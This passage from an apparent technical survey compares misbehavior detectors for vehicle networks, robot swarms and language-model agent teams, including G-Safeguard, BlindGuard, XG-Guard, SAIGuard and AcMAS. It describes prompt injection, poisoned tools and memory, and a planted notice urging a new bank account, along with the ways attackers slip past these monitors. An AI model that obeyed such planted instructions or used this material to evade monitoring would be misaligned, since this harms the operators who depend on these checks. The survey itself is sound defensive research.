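3. It groups reports whose conflict is below a threshold, and averages the largest group to get a reference opinion.
4. It classifies a sender as misbehaving if the conflict between its report and the reference exceeds the threshold.
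5. It lowers the trust in that sender by a revision weight, *RW* = *MC* (*DC* − *AC*) / (*MC* − *AC*). Here *DC* is the sender's conflict with the reference, *MC* is the largest such conflict and *AC* is the average.

The published update rule multiplies belief, disbelief and uncertainty by 1 − *RW*, so they no longer sum to 1. The example below multiplies only belief and uncertainty by this factor and assigns the rest to disbelief, which seems to be the intention.

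Suppose vehicle A has sent 18 correct reports and no false ones, so the expected trust in it is 0.95. Vehicle B has sent four of each, which gives 0.5. A reports that the gap is occupied and B reports that it is free, each with an uncertainty of 0.1. If the observations are fresh and all base rates are 0.5, the first step and average fusion give these opinions on whether the gap is free:

| | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected value |
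|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's report, discounted | 0 | 0.855 | 0.145 | 0.07 |
| B's report, discounted | 0.45 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Both, averaged | 0.09 | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

The fused opinion gives a 21% chance that the gap is free, so the merging car should wait. The conflict between the reports is 0.25, above the threshold of 0.15 to 0.2 that Müller and colleagues found reasonable at their intersection. With one vehicle on each side, there is no majority. If a roadside unit with the same record as A also reports that the gap is occupied, B becomes the outlier. Its revision weight is then 0.25, and trust in it falls from 0.5 to about 0.37.

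If B had started with A's spotless record, its revision weight would have been 0.63, and this one report would have cut trust in B from 0.95 to 0.36. Simply adding one failure to its record would have left trust at 0.90. The mechanism can therefore react quickly when an attacker takes over a vehicle with a good reputation. But an honest vehicle loses trust just as quickly if it is the only one to notice something.

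### Attackers, an intersection and the traffic of Cologne

Müller and colleagues assume that attackers can send false data in correctly formatted messages and use several pseudonyms at once. The broker knows the real identity behind each pseudonym, so it can detect a Sybil attack, in which one vehicle poses as many. They also assume that every attacker is physically on the road and that the broker and most nearby participants are honest. To rely less on an honest majority, the broker can place hidden observers, which are trusted units that take measurements but don't publish them. Attackers can then never be sure that they outnumber the witnesses.

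In the first simulation, set at the intersection, two cars on the main road conspired to discredit an honest roadside unit by misreporting the position of one of them. They didn't know that a third car was approaching. This led to a two-against-two dispute, which the broker resolved by comparing the parties' reports about the third car. The mechanism detected the joint attack in about 70% of cases and identified at least one attacker in about 80%. The attack succeeded in 5.7% to 11.7% of cases, depending on the threshold.

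In another test, the roadside unit was faulty and used the reference opinion to recalibrate itself. Over 1,000 runs, it estimated its measurement bias at 0.250 meters on average, and the true value was 0.25, so removing the unit would have been unnecessary.

The second simulation covered the traffic of the whole city of Cologne, with 10% of the participants misbehaving. When 10% of an honest vehicle's data was also wrong and the threshold was 0.1, the mechanism detected about 45% of misbehavior in a single measurement, with a false positive rate of about 10%. This simulation did not include the updating of trust. Müller and colleagues instead estimated the effect on bans with a simple rule, under which a vehicle is excluded if all three reports in a batch of three look false:

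- misbehaving vehicles excluded after 15 batches: 1 − (1 − 0.45³)¹⁵ = 76.1%
- honest vehicles excluded after 15 batches: 1 − (1 − 0.10³)¹⁵ = 1.49%

They conclude that the mechanism could remove most misbehaving vehicles within minutes. But the same rule would also exclude more and more honest vehicles the longer they drive. Half of them would be excluded after 693 batches, or about 35 minutes at one report per second. The calculation also treats errors in successive reports as independent, although a dirty sensor may cause many errors in a row.

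The base rate matters here too. Among 1,000 vehicles of which 100 misbehave, the rule would exclude about 76 misbehaving vehicles and 13 honest ones in the first 15 batches. If only one of the 1,000 misbehaved, the rule would exclude about 15 honest vehicles over the same period and might still miss the misbehaving one.

### What each system needs to know in advance

| | Motion rules (2011) | Trust mechanism (2019) |
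|---|---|---|
| What it checks | How a robot moves | What a vehicle or roadside unit reports |
| What designers must supply | Complete rules, a model of each robot's motion and the sensors' accuracy | Normal measurement error, base rates, a conflict threshold and the identities behind pseudonyms |
| Who must be honest | Every monitor | The broker and most participants nearby |
| What it can miss | False messages and small deviations | Dangerous driving that the vehicle reports truthfully |

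The trust mechanism doesn't need rules for how vehicles should drive, so it can handle vehicles of many makes, but it does need several observers of the same event. The motion monitor can identify a misbehaving robot from a single observer's data if the view is good enough, but only if its rules are complete. If the designers left out an unusual but legitimate maneuver, such as pulling over for an ambulance, the monitor would flag it as an intrusion.

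### Connected vehicles in 2026

Newer work on vehicles concentrates on false messages. *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Misbehaviour Reporting service; Release 2* (2026), a standard from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, specifies how vehicles report misbehavior to a central authority. It covers false or misleading messages, intentional or not. Detectors can check whether a message is physically plausible, or compare it with the sender's earlier messages, the vehicle's knowledge of its local surroundings, its own sensor readings, or messages of other kinds and from other senders.

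Each report has to include the suspicious message so the authority can check the accusation. The authority can then recommend a response such as revoking the sender's certificate. Unlike Müller and colleagues' broker, the authority must not be able to link a vehicle's temporary identity to its permanent one, which protects drivers' privacy. A vehicle doesn't report in real time or wait for a verdict, so it still needs its own way to decide whether to brake. The EU's certificate policy leaves the requirements for misbehavior reporting to a future release.

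Sedar and Kalalas (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data*, tested what happens when some of the data is missing, for instance because a building blocks the signal. They trained a detector by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct decisions and, in this case, penalizes missed misbehavior more than false alarms. They compared it with XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees, on a standard set of labeled vehicle messages called VeReMi. The F1 scores were:

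| False information | Learned detector, complete data | XGBoost, complete data | Learned detector, 20% missing at random | XGBoost, 20% missing at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same position every time | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Position shifted by a fixed amount | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Random position | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Random speed | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Delayed messages | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.41 |

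The learned detector was better in most cases, but it was much weaker against attackers who hid false values in the gaps. With random-speed attacks, 58% to 78% of these attempts evaded it, compared with at most 35% for XGBoost. Its accuracy stayed between 0.88 and 0.93 throughout, so that score alone would not have revealed the problem. Sedar and Kalalas attribute the weakness to the detector's reliance on sequences over time, which also helps it cope with ordinary gaps.

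Small errors are hard to detect even with complete data. Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, studied a participating vehicle that repeatedly shifts the apparent position of another car by up to half a meter, which can make the receiving car brake unnecessarily or too late. At a 5% false positive rate, the existing checks they measured, including CAD, detected at most about 13% of these attacks. Several detected close to 5%, the rate expected from flagging cases at random. CAD looks for large contradictions between maps, and a car shifted by half a meter still covers mostly the same patch of road.

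Zhang and colleagues built a new check that examines the data around each car that could affect the driving decision, instead of averaging over the whole scene. It detected 58% to 84% of the attacks on simulated data and about half on recordings from real roads. It depends on the false data being unusually strong, and caught only 9% to 15% of a weaker, less effective form of attack. Its false positive rate was 5%, and vehicles share this data 10 to 20 times a second, so a car that checked every frame could have a false alarm every one or two seconds.

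Detection scores on recorded messages don't show whether an undetected false message would cause a crash or a false alarm would cause needless braking. To study this, *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) presents a simulation framework that follows a false message through the network to the receiving car's decision and movement, and then to the effects on other vehicles.

### Robot swarms that vote out intruders

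In an open swarm, robots can join and leave during a task, so an attacker can try to gain a majority by repeatedly sending in new robots. In *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) let the swarm vote on which robots to remove. A DAO, or decentralized autonomous organization, is a group whose rules run as code on a blockchain, a shared record that its members maintain together. Each robot uses its own method to compile a list of suspects, and the code removes any robot that appears on at least half of the submitted lists.

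The robots had to estimate how much of a floor was white, and the correct answer was 25%. Naive intruders always reported 0%. Smarter ones exploited an earlier detector that accepted any report within 10 percentage points of the swarm's current average. They reported 9 points below that average, which pulled it down without triggering the detector. The detector also failed when half of the original swarm was malicious, because the honest newcomers then looked like outliers.

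Zakir and colleagues compared two probations for newcomers, who had to submit either one or ten valid estimates before they could vote. They ran each simulation ten times, starting with 12 robots. In the hardest test for a healthy swarm, two intruders joined at intervals and two more joined after every removal. Intruders reached as much as 80% of the swarm with the longer probation and 100% with the shorter. During the last 15 minutes, when no new intruders arrived, their share fell below a third with the longer probation but stayed high with the shorter. The longer probation let honest robots recover even as a minority, because most intruders could not yet vote.

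The longer probation generally reduced wrongful removals but did not eliminate them. The robots treated nearly identical estimates as a sign of collusion, but honest robots also produce similar estimates as they approach the right answer. A physical demonstration with eight robots showed a pattern similar to that in the simulations, but it included only one run for each of the four settings. An attacker could still behave well for ten estimates and then begin voting against honest robots.

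Permanent removal is also a harsh response to a temporary fault. *Swarm Oracle* (2025) points out that a robot with a dirty sensor can look exactly like one that deliberately reports false data. Its reputation system lets faulty robots keep participating, and they may regain their reputation if they recover.

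## Finding compromised language-model agents from their message graph

Messages from language-model agents are harder to compare than reports from robots estimating how much of a floor is white, because the robots report numbers while the agents exchange sentences, and two honest agents rarely word the same conclusion the same way. One family of detectors therefore converts each message into numbers and treats the team's conversation as an interaction graph, with agents as nodes and messages as edges. The detector looks for nodes that stand out and removes their edges, so the other agents stop receiving their messages.

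*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a detector trained on labeled attacks. Three later systems each change part of this design. BlindGuard needs no labeled attacks, XG-Guard also examines individual words, and SAIGuard checks messages before the agents receive them.

### From a conversation to a score

The agents work in rounds. In each round, every agent reads the messages from the agents connected to it and writes a reply. G-Safeguard then goes through five steps.

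1. It converts each agent's messages into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. A small pretrained language model does this, and it gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors.
2. It attaches the vector to the agent's node. Each edge also gets a vector, which summarizes what one agent has sent the other so far.
3. A graph neural network, a program that learns from data arranged as a graph, combines each node's vector with those of its neighbors.
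4. It turns each combined vector into the probability that the agent is compromised.
5. It removes the outgoing edges of the suspects before the next round.

The update in the third step is:

new *h*ᵢ = COMB(*h*ᵢ, AGGR{ψ(*h*ⱼ, *e*ᵢⱼ) for every agent *j* that sends messages to *i*})

Here *h*ᵢ is the vector of agent *i* and *e*ᵢⱼ is the vector of the edge between *i* and *j*. The function ψ mixes a sender's vector with the edge's vector, AGGR merges the results from all senders (by averaging them, for example), and COMB merges that with the agent's own vector. Running the update twice brings in information from agents two steps away. The fourth step is:

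*p*ᵢ = σ(*f*(*h*ᵢ)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˣ)

The function *f* reduces the vector to a single number, and σ converts that number into a probability. A value of 2 becomes 0.88, and −2 becomes 0.12. Training adjusts ψ, COMB and *f* to bring the probabilities closer to the labels.

Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, use a different score because they have no labels to match. Their system places three vectors side by side for each agent: its own, the average of its neighbors' and the average of the whole team's. A small neural network condenses the three into one vector *z*ᵢ. The score for a team of *N* agents is:

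*s*ᵢ = −(1/*N*) × the sum of cos(*z*ᵢ, *z*ⱼ) over all agents *j*

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. An agent that resembles its teammates gets a score near −1, and a higher score is more suspicious.

### A four-agent example

Suppose agents A, B, C and D are choosing a supplier and are linked in a ring, so A exchanges messages with B and D, B with A and C, and so on. For simplicity, each message becomes two numbers, the first for talk of prices and the second for talk of bank details, although the numbers in a real vector have no such labels. A discusses only prices, while B and C also mention payment. D has read a planted notice and only urges the others to use a new account number.

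| Agent | Message vector | Score from messages alone | Score after blending with neighbors | Score with the three parts side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | −0.69 | −0.94 | −0.84 |
| B | (0.96, 0.28) | −0.79 | −0.92 | −0.89 |
| C | (0.8, 0.6) | −0.83 | −0.95 | −0.90 |
| D | (0, 1) | −0.47 | −0.90 | −0.76 |

In the first column of scores, D's cosines with A, B, C and itself are 0, 0.28, 0.6 and 1. Their average is 0.47, so D's score is −0.47, the highest of the four. The detector cuts D's edges, and A, B and C continue as a chain.

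The next column uses a crude version of the network's update, in which each new vector is half the agent's own and half the average of its neighbors'. D's vector becomes (0.45, 0.65), much closer to the others. D still has the highest score, but its lead over the next agent shrinks from 0.22 to less than 0.02. Blending with neighbors can therefore hide the agent the detector is looking for. The last column keeps the three parts separate, as BlindGuard does before its learned step, and D's lead rises to 0.08.

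Here the messages alone separate D best, so the graph may not be needed. Miao and colleagues tested this by applying the score directly to the untrained message vectors. They measured AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen attacker above a randomly chosen honest agent (50% is guessing). For one type of attack on teams with a central agent, AUC was 66% without the trained network and 86% with it. On randomly connected teams, the untrained version did slightly better, at 78% against 75%. The network helped in most of their comparisons, but part of the gain may come from the training rather than the graph.

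### The common tests

The four systems share most of their test material. The agents answer multiple-choice questions about common sense (CSQA) or academic subjects (MMLU), solve school math problems (GSM8K), use tools (InjecAgent), or answer questions using supplied documents (PoisonRAG). The standard team has eight agents, three of them attackers, connected as a chain, a tree, a star or at random. A star has one central agent that exchanges messages with all the others.

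In a prompt injection test, the researchers instruct the attackers to argue for a wrong answer. In a tool attack, an attacker finds an instruction hidden in a tool's output and passes it on. In a memory attack, the attacker's memory contains false material. SAIGuard's tests also include hijacking, in which someone alters a message between two honest agents.

| | G-Safeguard | BlindGuard | XG-Guard | SAIGuard |
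|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Conversations with labeled attackers | Normal conversations | Normal conversations | Normal conversations |
| What it adds | Judges messages and connections together | Artificial anomalies in place of real attacks | Word-level evidence and explanations | A check before delivery |
| Response | Cuts outgoing edges | Cuts edges in both directions | Cuts edges in both directions | Blocks or regenerates a message |
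| Team sizes | 8, then 20 to 80 | 8, then 20 and 50 | 8 | 8, then 20 to 80 |
| Models behind the agents | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3, two Qwen3 models | GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3, one Qwen3 model | GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and V3.2, one Qwen3 model |
| Compared with | No defense | No defense, G-Safeguard and three general graph detectors | The same, plus BlindGuard | The same, plus BlindGuard and XG-Guard |

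All these models are well behind those of late 2026, so the tests don't show how easily an attacker could mislead current agents. The scores also can't be compared across papers, even when the metrics have the same name. Wang and colleagues define attack success rate as the share of agents that behave maliciously or incorrectly, which includes ordinary wrong answers, while SAIGuard's developers define it as the share of tasks on which the attack succeeded.

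### Training with and without examples of attacks

Without a defense, wrong answers can spread quickly. In Wang and colleagues' star-shaped teams running on DeepSeek-V3, 25% of agents gave wrong or malicious answers to the common-sense questions at the start, and 74% did after three rounds of discussion. With G-Safeguard, the final figure was 29%. The attackers still gave wrong answers, but the detector mostly stopped them from persuading the other agents.

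G-Safeguard's results were less consistent against tool attacks. In tree-shaped teams running on GPT-4o mini, it cut the attack success rate from 47.5% to about 4%. But with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the rate rose in all four team shapes, including from 17% to 25% in the star. Wang and colleagues had trained the detector on conversations between GPT-4o mini agents, so it may have transferred poorly, but they don't explain the reversal. On mathematics tasks, there was little to defend against because the attackers rarely changed the other agents' answers.

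The detector transferred to larger teams without retraining. Wang and colleagues trained it on teams of eight agents and applied it to teams of 20 to 80. With 65 agents, it reduced the attack success rate after three rounds from 51% to 12%. Collecting labeled conversations from large teams would have been much more expensive than collecting them from small ones.

The main weakness of labeled training, which signature detection shares, is that it prepares the detector for known attacks rather than new ones. Miao and colleagues trained G-Safeguard on prompt injection and then tested it on memory attacks. Its AUC was between 60% and 64%, depending on how the agents were connected, compared with about 94% to 96% when its training had covered memory attacks.

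BlindGuard uses artificial anomalies instead. During training, it takes some normal message vectors and pushes each one in a random direction:

new *x* = *x* + α × (length of *x*) × (a random direction)

Miao and colleagues set α to 0.8, so A's vector in the example, (1, 0), might become (1, 0.8). Training then pulls the normal agents' vectors together and pushes the altered ones away from them. Training includes no real attacks, so the method assumes that a real attack also moves a message away from the team's normal range.

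On the memory attacks that G-Safeguard had not trained on, BlindGuard's AUC was 73% to 79%, which is clearly better than G-Safeguard's but still means many errors. Across all the main tests, BlindGuard's AUC ranged from 60% on mathematics tasks with agents connected in a tree to 94% on tool attacks with agents connected in a star. G-Safeguard stayed above 93% whenever it had labeled examples of the attack. A company that knows which attack to expect is therefore better off training G-Safeguard on labeled examples of it. Otherwise, BlindGuard is the safer choice.

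BlindGuard also limited the damage in larger teams, cutting the success rate of memory attacks from 30% to 6% with 20 agents and from 21% to 4% with 50. It added little time because running the language models takes up most of it. Three rounds of discussion took an average of 0.56 minutes with BlindGuard and 0.53 without.

### Evidence in single words

A single vector for a whole message can hide a short malicious passage. If the researcher on the purchasing team writes 300 words about chairs and ten about a new bank account, the vector will mostly reflect the chairs. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents XG-Guard, which examines both the whole message and its tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model splits text into.

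XG-Guard calculates the theme of the discussion by averaging the vectors of all the agents. An agent's message-level score is its distance from that theme. A word-level score works the same way, using the average distance of the agent's tokens from a theme calculated from everybody's tokens. After putting both scores on the same scale, the system combines them:

*s* = *s*(message) + Cov × *s*(word)

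Cov is the covariance of the two scores, which measures whether they rise and fall together. It is positive when the same agents look unusual on both scores, and the word-level score then adds to the total. If the scores differ on which agents look unusual, Cov is negative and reverses the word-level score. The rule includes this reversal because malicious phrases have a strong effect on tokens and can pull the word-level theme toward the attackers, making the honest agents look unusual.

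On tool attacks in tree-shaped teams, the full system had an AUC of 99.6%. Replacing the rule with a plain average of the two scores lowered AUC to 48%, about the same as guessing. Removing the word-level evidence lowered it only to 91%. But the rule always follows the message-level score when the two conflict, so it offers no protection when that score is wrong.

Pan and colleagues compared XG-Guard with BlindGuard under the same conditions, using six sets of tasks and attacks and four team shapes. XG-Guard's AUC was higher in every case, ranging from 87% to 99.6%, compared with 56% to 94% for BlindGuard. Results of 87.1% and 89.8% contradict the paper's statement that XG-Guard exceeded 90% in all settings. The largest gap was on mathematics tasks with a tree-shaped team, where XG-Guard scored 97% and BlindGuard 56%.

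Better ranking didn't always reduce the damage. On academic questions, with the agents connected in a tree, the attack success rate was 21% with XG-Guard and 18% with BlindGuard, even though XG-Guard identified the attackers more accurately. The outcome also depends on which agents the attackers persuade before the detector acts, and on which honest agents it disconnects by mistake.

XG-Guard's word-level scores also serve as explanations. In one case the system highlighted "should be accepted as accurate" in an attacker's message, and in another "find the personal details". An analyst could check such an alert in seconds. The system sometimes highlights punctuation marks because the language model that produces the vectors mixes information from nearby words into the vectors for punctuation. The highlighted text raised the score, but it may not be what caused the agent to misbehave.

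### Checking a message before delivery

G-Safeguard, BlindGuard and XG-Guard all run only after an agent has produced an answer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some agents are already compromised by the time G-Safeguard identifies an attacker. If the buyer agent has already sent a payment, cutting its edges in the message graph won't reverse the payment.

*SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) is designed to intervene earlier, by estimating how a message would affect the team before the recipient acts on it.

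1. It gives each agent a vector that covers its role, memory, tools and past messages.
2. It adds the new message to the recipient's vector and leaves the other agents unchanged.
3. It runs a graph neural network over the team. Each layer of the network stands for one round of discussion, and the standard version has two layers.
4. A second network, trained only on normal conversations, tries to reconstruct the resulting vectors for each agent and for the team as a whole. It does this well for familiar patterns and badly for unfamiliar ones.
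5. If any reconstruction error exceeds its threshold, the system flags the message.

This simulation uses vectors and doesn't run the language models. It can estimate whether a message would push the team into an unusual state, but it can't predict whether the buyer would pay a particular account.

The threshold comes from the errors on normal conversations:

threshold = median + *k* × 1.4826 × MAD

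MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the errors from their median. Shi and colleagues set *k* to 3. If five normal messages had errors of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 7, the median would be 2, the MAD would be 1, and the threshold would be about 6.4. Extreme values like the 7 have little effect on a median, so a few odd messages in the training data don't raise the threshold much.

False alarms could still add up. A team of eight produces nine errors for every message, one for each agent and one for the team. If the errors were independent and followed a bell curve, about 12,000 of every million harmless messages would exceed at least one threshold. Real errors won't fit those assumptions exactly, so the rate has to be measured on ordinary traffic. Shi and colleagues report a precision of 98.4% and a recall of 99.0% on memory attacks, but that precision depends on the share of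 test messages that were malicious.

The system responds to the message instead of isolating the agent. It blocks a malicious message from outside the team. If somebody has altered a message between two honest agents, it deletes the message and has the sender write it again. In Shi and colleagues' tests, averaged over the four team shapes, the results were:

| Attack | Correct answers: no defense | Correct answers: XG-Guard | Correct answers: SAIGuard | Attack success: no defense | Attack success: XG-Guard | Attack success: SAIGuard |
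|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 85% | 87% | 88% | 19% | 9% | 8% |
| Tool attack | 40% | 68% | 88% | 54% | 18% | 10% |
| Memory attack | 53% | 78% | 94% | 51% | 39% | 3% |
| Hijacked messages | 78% | 87% | 89% | 14% | 0.5% | 0% |

SAIGuard's advantage is large for tool and memory attacks and small for the other two. Part of it probably comes from how SAIGuard repairs agents. When it detected a malicious prompt in these tests, it replaced the prompt with a benign one, so the compromised agent resumed work as an honest one. The isolation methods had to finish the task with fewer agents. A company could make the same repair if it kept a clean copy of each agent's instructions, but it would also have to know that the instructions were the problem.

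The simulation improved detection less than its prominence in the design suggests. On memory attacks, removing it reduced the full system's F1 from 98.7% to 96.0%. Most of the malicious messages were apparently unusual enough to detect without estimating their effect on the team.

### Where the assumptions fail

All four detectors rely on the attack being visible in the text. Miao and colleagues examined a case where agents had to estimate the chance that a student would need to hand in homework. Some malicious agents stayed on topic and raised plausible doubts, for example about the teacher's mood. BlindGuard missed them because their messages resembled the rest of the discussion. The buyer that picks the expensive supplier and records "faster delivery" would be just as hard to find.

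Miao and colleagues also tested attackers that were given the correct answer and told to copy its style of reasoning while defending the wrong one. BlindGuard's AUC was between 76% and 84%, similar to its results on ordinary prompt injection. In another test, one attacker wrote something irrelevant to draw attention away from the others. The attack success rate in the star network was 17% with BlindGuard, 20% with G-Safeguard and 36% with no defense. These results are encouraging, but the attackers followed fixed instructions. A real attacker could test many wordings against a copy of the detector and keep those that evade it.

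The detectors are also designed for conversations that run in rounds. In the purchasing team, the researcher might send six messages while the reviewer waits for an order to check, so there is no common moment at which to compare them. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), who developed a rival detector, report in *When Agents Go Rogue* that G-Safeguard's F1 on common-sense questions fell from 0.74 to 0.46 when the agents worked at their own pace.

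The assumption that honest agents resemble one another may be the most serious problem for the purchasing team. In Wang and colleagues' prompt injection tests, every honest agent had the same instructions apart from its number and worked on the same question, so it's not surprising that their messages looked alike. In the purchasing team, the record-keeper writes about invoice numbers while the researcher writes about chairs, so an honest record-keeper could be the most unusual member every day. Even in the homework case, where the agents had no separate roles, BlindGuard flagged honest agents because they wrote a short calculation or added an assumption of their own.

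Some evidence suggests that detectors can handle specialized roles. Wang and colleagues assigned different roles to agents using CAMEL, a framework for role-playing agents, and G-Safeguard still identified attackers with more than 80% accuracy. But G-Safeguard learns from labels and doesn't have to treat every difference as suspicious, whereas BlindGuard's score and XG-Guard's theme both depend directly on comparing teammates. SAIGuard should in principle handle specialized roles better, because it includes each agent's role in its vector and learns what is normal for the team from clean conversations.

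Comparing agents with their teammates requires an honest majority, as do the voting schemes for computers and robots. If most of the team repeats a false account number, that number becomes the theme of the discussion and an agent that objects looks like the outlier.

In the main tests of BlindGuard and XG-Guard, the detector is given the number of attackers. There are three, so it flags the three agents with the highest scores. Without an attack, the same rule would flag three honest agents out of eight. Miao and colleagues also tried a fixed threshold, which doesn't require this number. The results were similar in some cases and worse in others. In a star network, memory attacks succeeded 16% of the time with the threshold and 9% when the detector flagged the top three.

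### What it costs to cut an agent off

Miao and colleagues ran BlindGuard on conversations without any attackers to see whether it disrupted normal work. The teams answered about 90% of one set of questions correctly without a defense and between 88% and 90% with BlindGuard. On another set, accuracy was 100% either way. But any agent in these teams could answer the question alone, so losing a few of them hardly mattered. The results may not apply to the purchasing team, which has only one buyer.

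Xu and colleagues measured how G-Safeguard and BlindGuard affected task completion in a team of five specialist agents. One agent identified the names in a question, others found documents, selected evidence and reasoned about it, and the last wrote the answer. The paper reports that the share of tasks completed fell from 96% to 68% with G-Safeguard and to 66% with BlindGuard. A task counted as completed if the team produced any final answer, right or wrong, so the share of useful answers may have been even lower.

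The damage also depends on the agent's position. In one of Miao and colleagues' star-shaped teams, BlindGuard wrongly flagged the honest agent at the center and cut its connections. This stopped the attack because the false answer had no other path to the outer agents. The mistake looks like a success when measured by the attack success rate, but it also ended all communication within the team, which would be disastrous if the agents needed one another's work.

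Removing an agent's edges may also fail to contain it. Its messages stop, but a compromised purchasing agent can still make payments until somebody revokes its access to the payment tool, and any false notes it left in shared memory remain there. G-Safeguard cuts only outgoing edges, so the suspect still receives everything its teammates send it, including confidential information.

Researchers have proposed less disruptive alternatives to cutting off a suspect agent. Wang and colleagues suggest filtering its messages or alerting a user. SAIGuard removes the bad message and keeps the agent, which works well when the sender is not compromised and somebody altered its message on the way. If the sender is compromised, asking it to rewrite the message may produce the same false account number in different words. The operator then has to repair the agent or give its job to another one. For the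 buyer, that could mean holding its payments for a person to approve while the other agents continue to compare prices.

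## Finding compromised agents from the model's internal activations

When the buyer writes "faster delivery" after reading a planted line, a detector that examines only messages has little evidence that the buyer is compromised. Xu and colleagues built AcMAS for such cases. It examines the numbers that a language model computes while writing messages instead of the messages themselves, on the theory that a planted instruction changes those numbers even if the text looks ordinary. AcMAS also tries to repair a flagged agent by adjusting the same numbers, so that a team doesn't lose its only buyer.

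### From activations to a score

A language model represents each token as a vector of several thousand numbers, which successive layers adjust using the tokens that came before. These internal vectors are called activations. By the final layer, the vector reflects the agent's instructions, the documents it has read and the text it has written so far, and the model uses it to choose the next token. Activations can therefore reflect a web page that the agent read but never mentioned, whereas a message-graph detector gets its vectors from a separate small model that reads the finished message.

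AcMAS works in four steps.

1. It runs the agents on tasks known to be free of attacks, and records the final-layer vector *h* of the last token in each response.
2. It divides each vector by its length, ‖*h*‖, so that only the direction matters, and averages the results. This average is the prototype, μ.
3. It scores each new response by δ = 1 − ⟨*h*/‖*h*‖, μ⟩. The angle brackets mean multiplying the matching entries of the two vectors and adding up the products.
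4. It flags the agent if δ exceeds a threshold.

The prototype can be built from normal runs alone, but setting the threshold requires examples of attacks. Xu and colleagues tried different thresholds on labeled normal and compromised agents and kept the one with the highest F1. The best value was between 0.10 and 0.14 in all five test settings, and they used 0.12 as the default.

Suppose the vectors have only two numbers and the normal runs produced (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). The prototype is then (0.9, 0.3).

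| Reading | Score δ | Flagged at 0.12? |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), from a normal run | 0.10 | No |
| (0.8, 0.6), from a normal run | 0.10 | No |
| (0.96, 0.28), new | 0.05 | No |
| (0, 1), new | 0.70 | Yes |

The two normal readings are close to the threshold because they point in different directions and the prototype lies between them. The more varied an agent's normal work, the higher its normal scores and the less room there is for a threshold. In Xu and colleagues' tests, lowering the threshold to 0.08 raised the false positive rate to 12%, and raising it to 0.16 made the detector miss 15% of compromised agents.

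### A moving prototype and a fixed one

In teams that work in rounds, AcMAS updates the prototype after each round:

new μ = 0.7 × old μ + 0.3 × the average unit-length vector of the agents it did not flag

If the unflagged agents in the example average (0.96, 0.28), the prototype moves from (0.9, 0.3) to about (0.92, 0.29). This update adjusts the definition of normal as the discussion changes. Without it, F1 fell from 0.95 to 0.87 on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents.

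An attacker could also use the update to shift the prototype gradually, as with the self-updating profiles of older anomaly detectors. In a team of five with nobody flagged, each agent contributes 6% of the next prototype, even a compromised one that the detector missed. The update rule already admits only readings that the detector classifies as benign, which is the defense Xu and colleagues suggest, but this doesn't stop an attacker who stays below the threshold.

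When agents work at their own pace, there are no rounds to compare, so AcMAS keeps a fixed prototype from the initial clean runs and scores each agent against it whenever the agent finishes a response. An attacker can't gradually shift a fixed prototype, but this approach relies on normal activations staying similar as the work changes.

### Repair by steering

Changing a model's activations while it runs is known as steering. AcMAS moves the flagged vector toward the prototype:

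corrected *h* = *h* + λ(μ − *h*)

The strength λ is (δ − 0.12) / (0.35 − 0.12), kept between 0 and 1. Xu and colleagues chose 0.35 because about 95% of the compromised agents in their validation data scored below it. AcMAS inserts the corrected vector into the final layer and has the model write its response again.

With a strength of 0.5, the reading (0, 1) becomes (0.45, 0.65). Its score falls from 0.70 to about 0.24, which is still above the threshold. The actual rule would set the strength to 1, because 0.70 is far above 0.35, and the corrected vector would be the prototype itself. The prototype is the same for every question, so full correction removes whatever the original vector contained about the current task.

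The published formula also combines vectors of different scales. The prototype is an average of vectors of length 1, but *h* keeps its original length, which can be much larger. If the reading were (0, 100) instead of (0, 1), a half-strength correction would give (0.45, 50.15), which points in almost the same direction as the reading and still scores 0.69. A working version presumably rescales one of the two vectors first.

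### What the experiments found

Xu and colleagues tested three families of attack: prompt injection worded to resemble ordinary text, manipulated tool outputs, and poisoned memory. The main tests used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, with up to 40% of the agents compromised. Averaged over the five test settings, the results were:

| | AcMAS | G-Safeguard | BlindGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, agents working in rounds | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
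| F1, agents working at their own pace | 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Tasks completed | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Attack success (0.88 with no defense) | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

For agents working at their own pace, the paper's headline comparison is 0.93 for AcMAS against 0.38. The 0.38 appears to be the average of the two graph detectors, whereas the 0.72 for agents working in rounds is G-Safeguard's result alone. Compared with G-Safeguard only, AcMAS leads by about 0.22 when agents work in rounds and 0.50 when they work at their own pace.

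For stealthy attacks, the paper separately reports 0.95 compared with 0.74 in rounds, and 0.94 compared with 0.46 without them. These figures match the results for disguised prompt injection on common-sense questions. The abstract also describes the averages over all attacks as results against stealthy attacks, but some were not subtle, such as a poisoned memory stating that Groundhog Day falls on March 15 "in an alternate universe".

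A task counts as completed even if the answer is wrong, so accuracy is a better test of the repair:

| Correct answers | No attack | Attack, no defense | G-Safeguard | AcMAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense questions | 98.9% | 16.1% | 78.9% | 98.6% |
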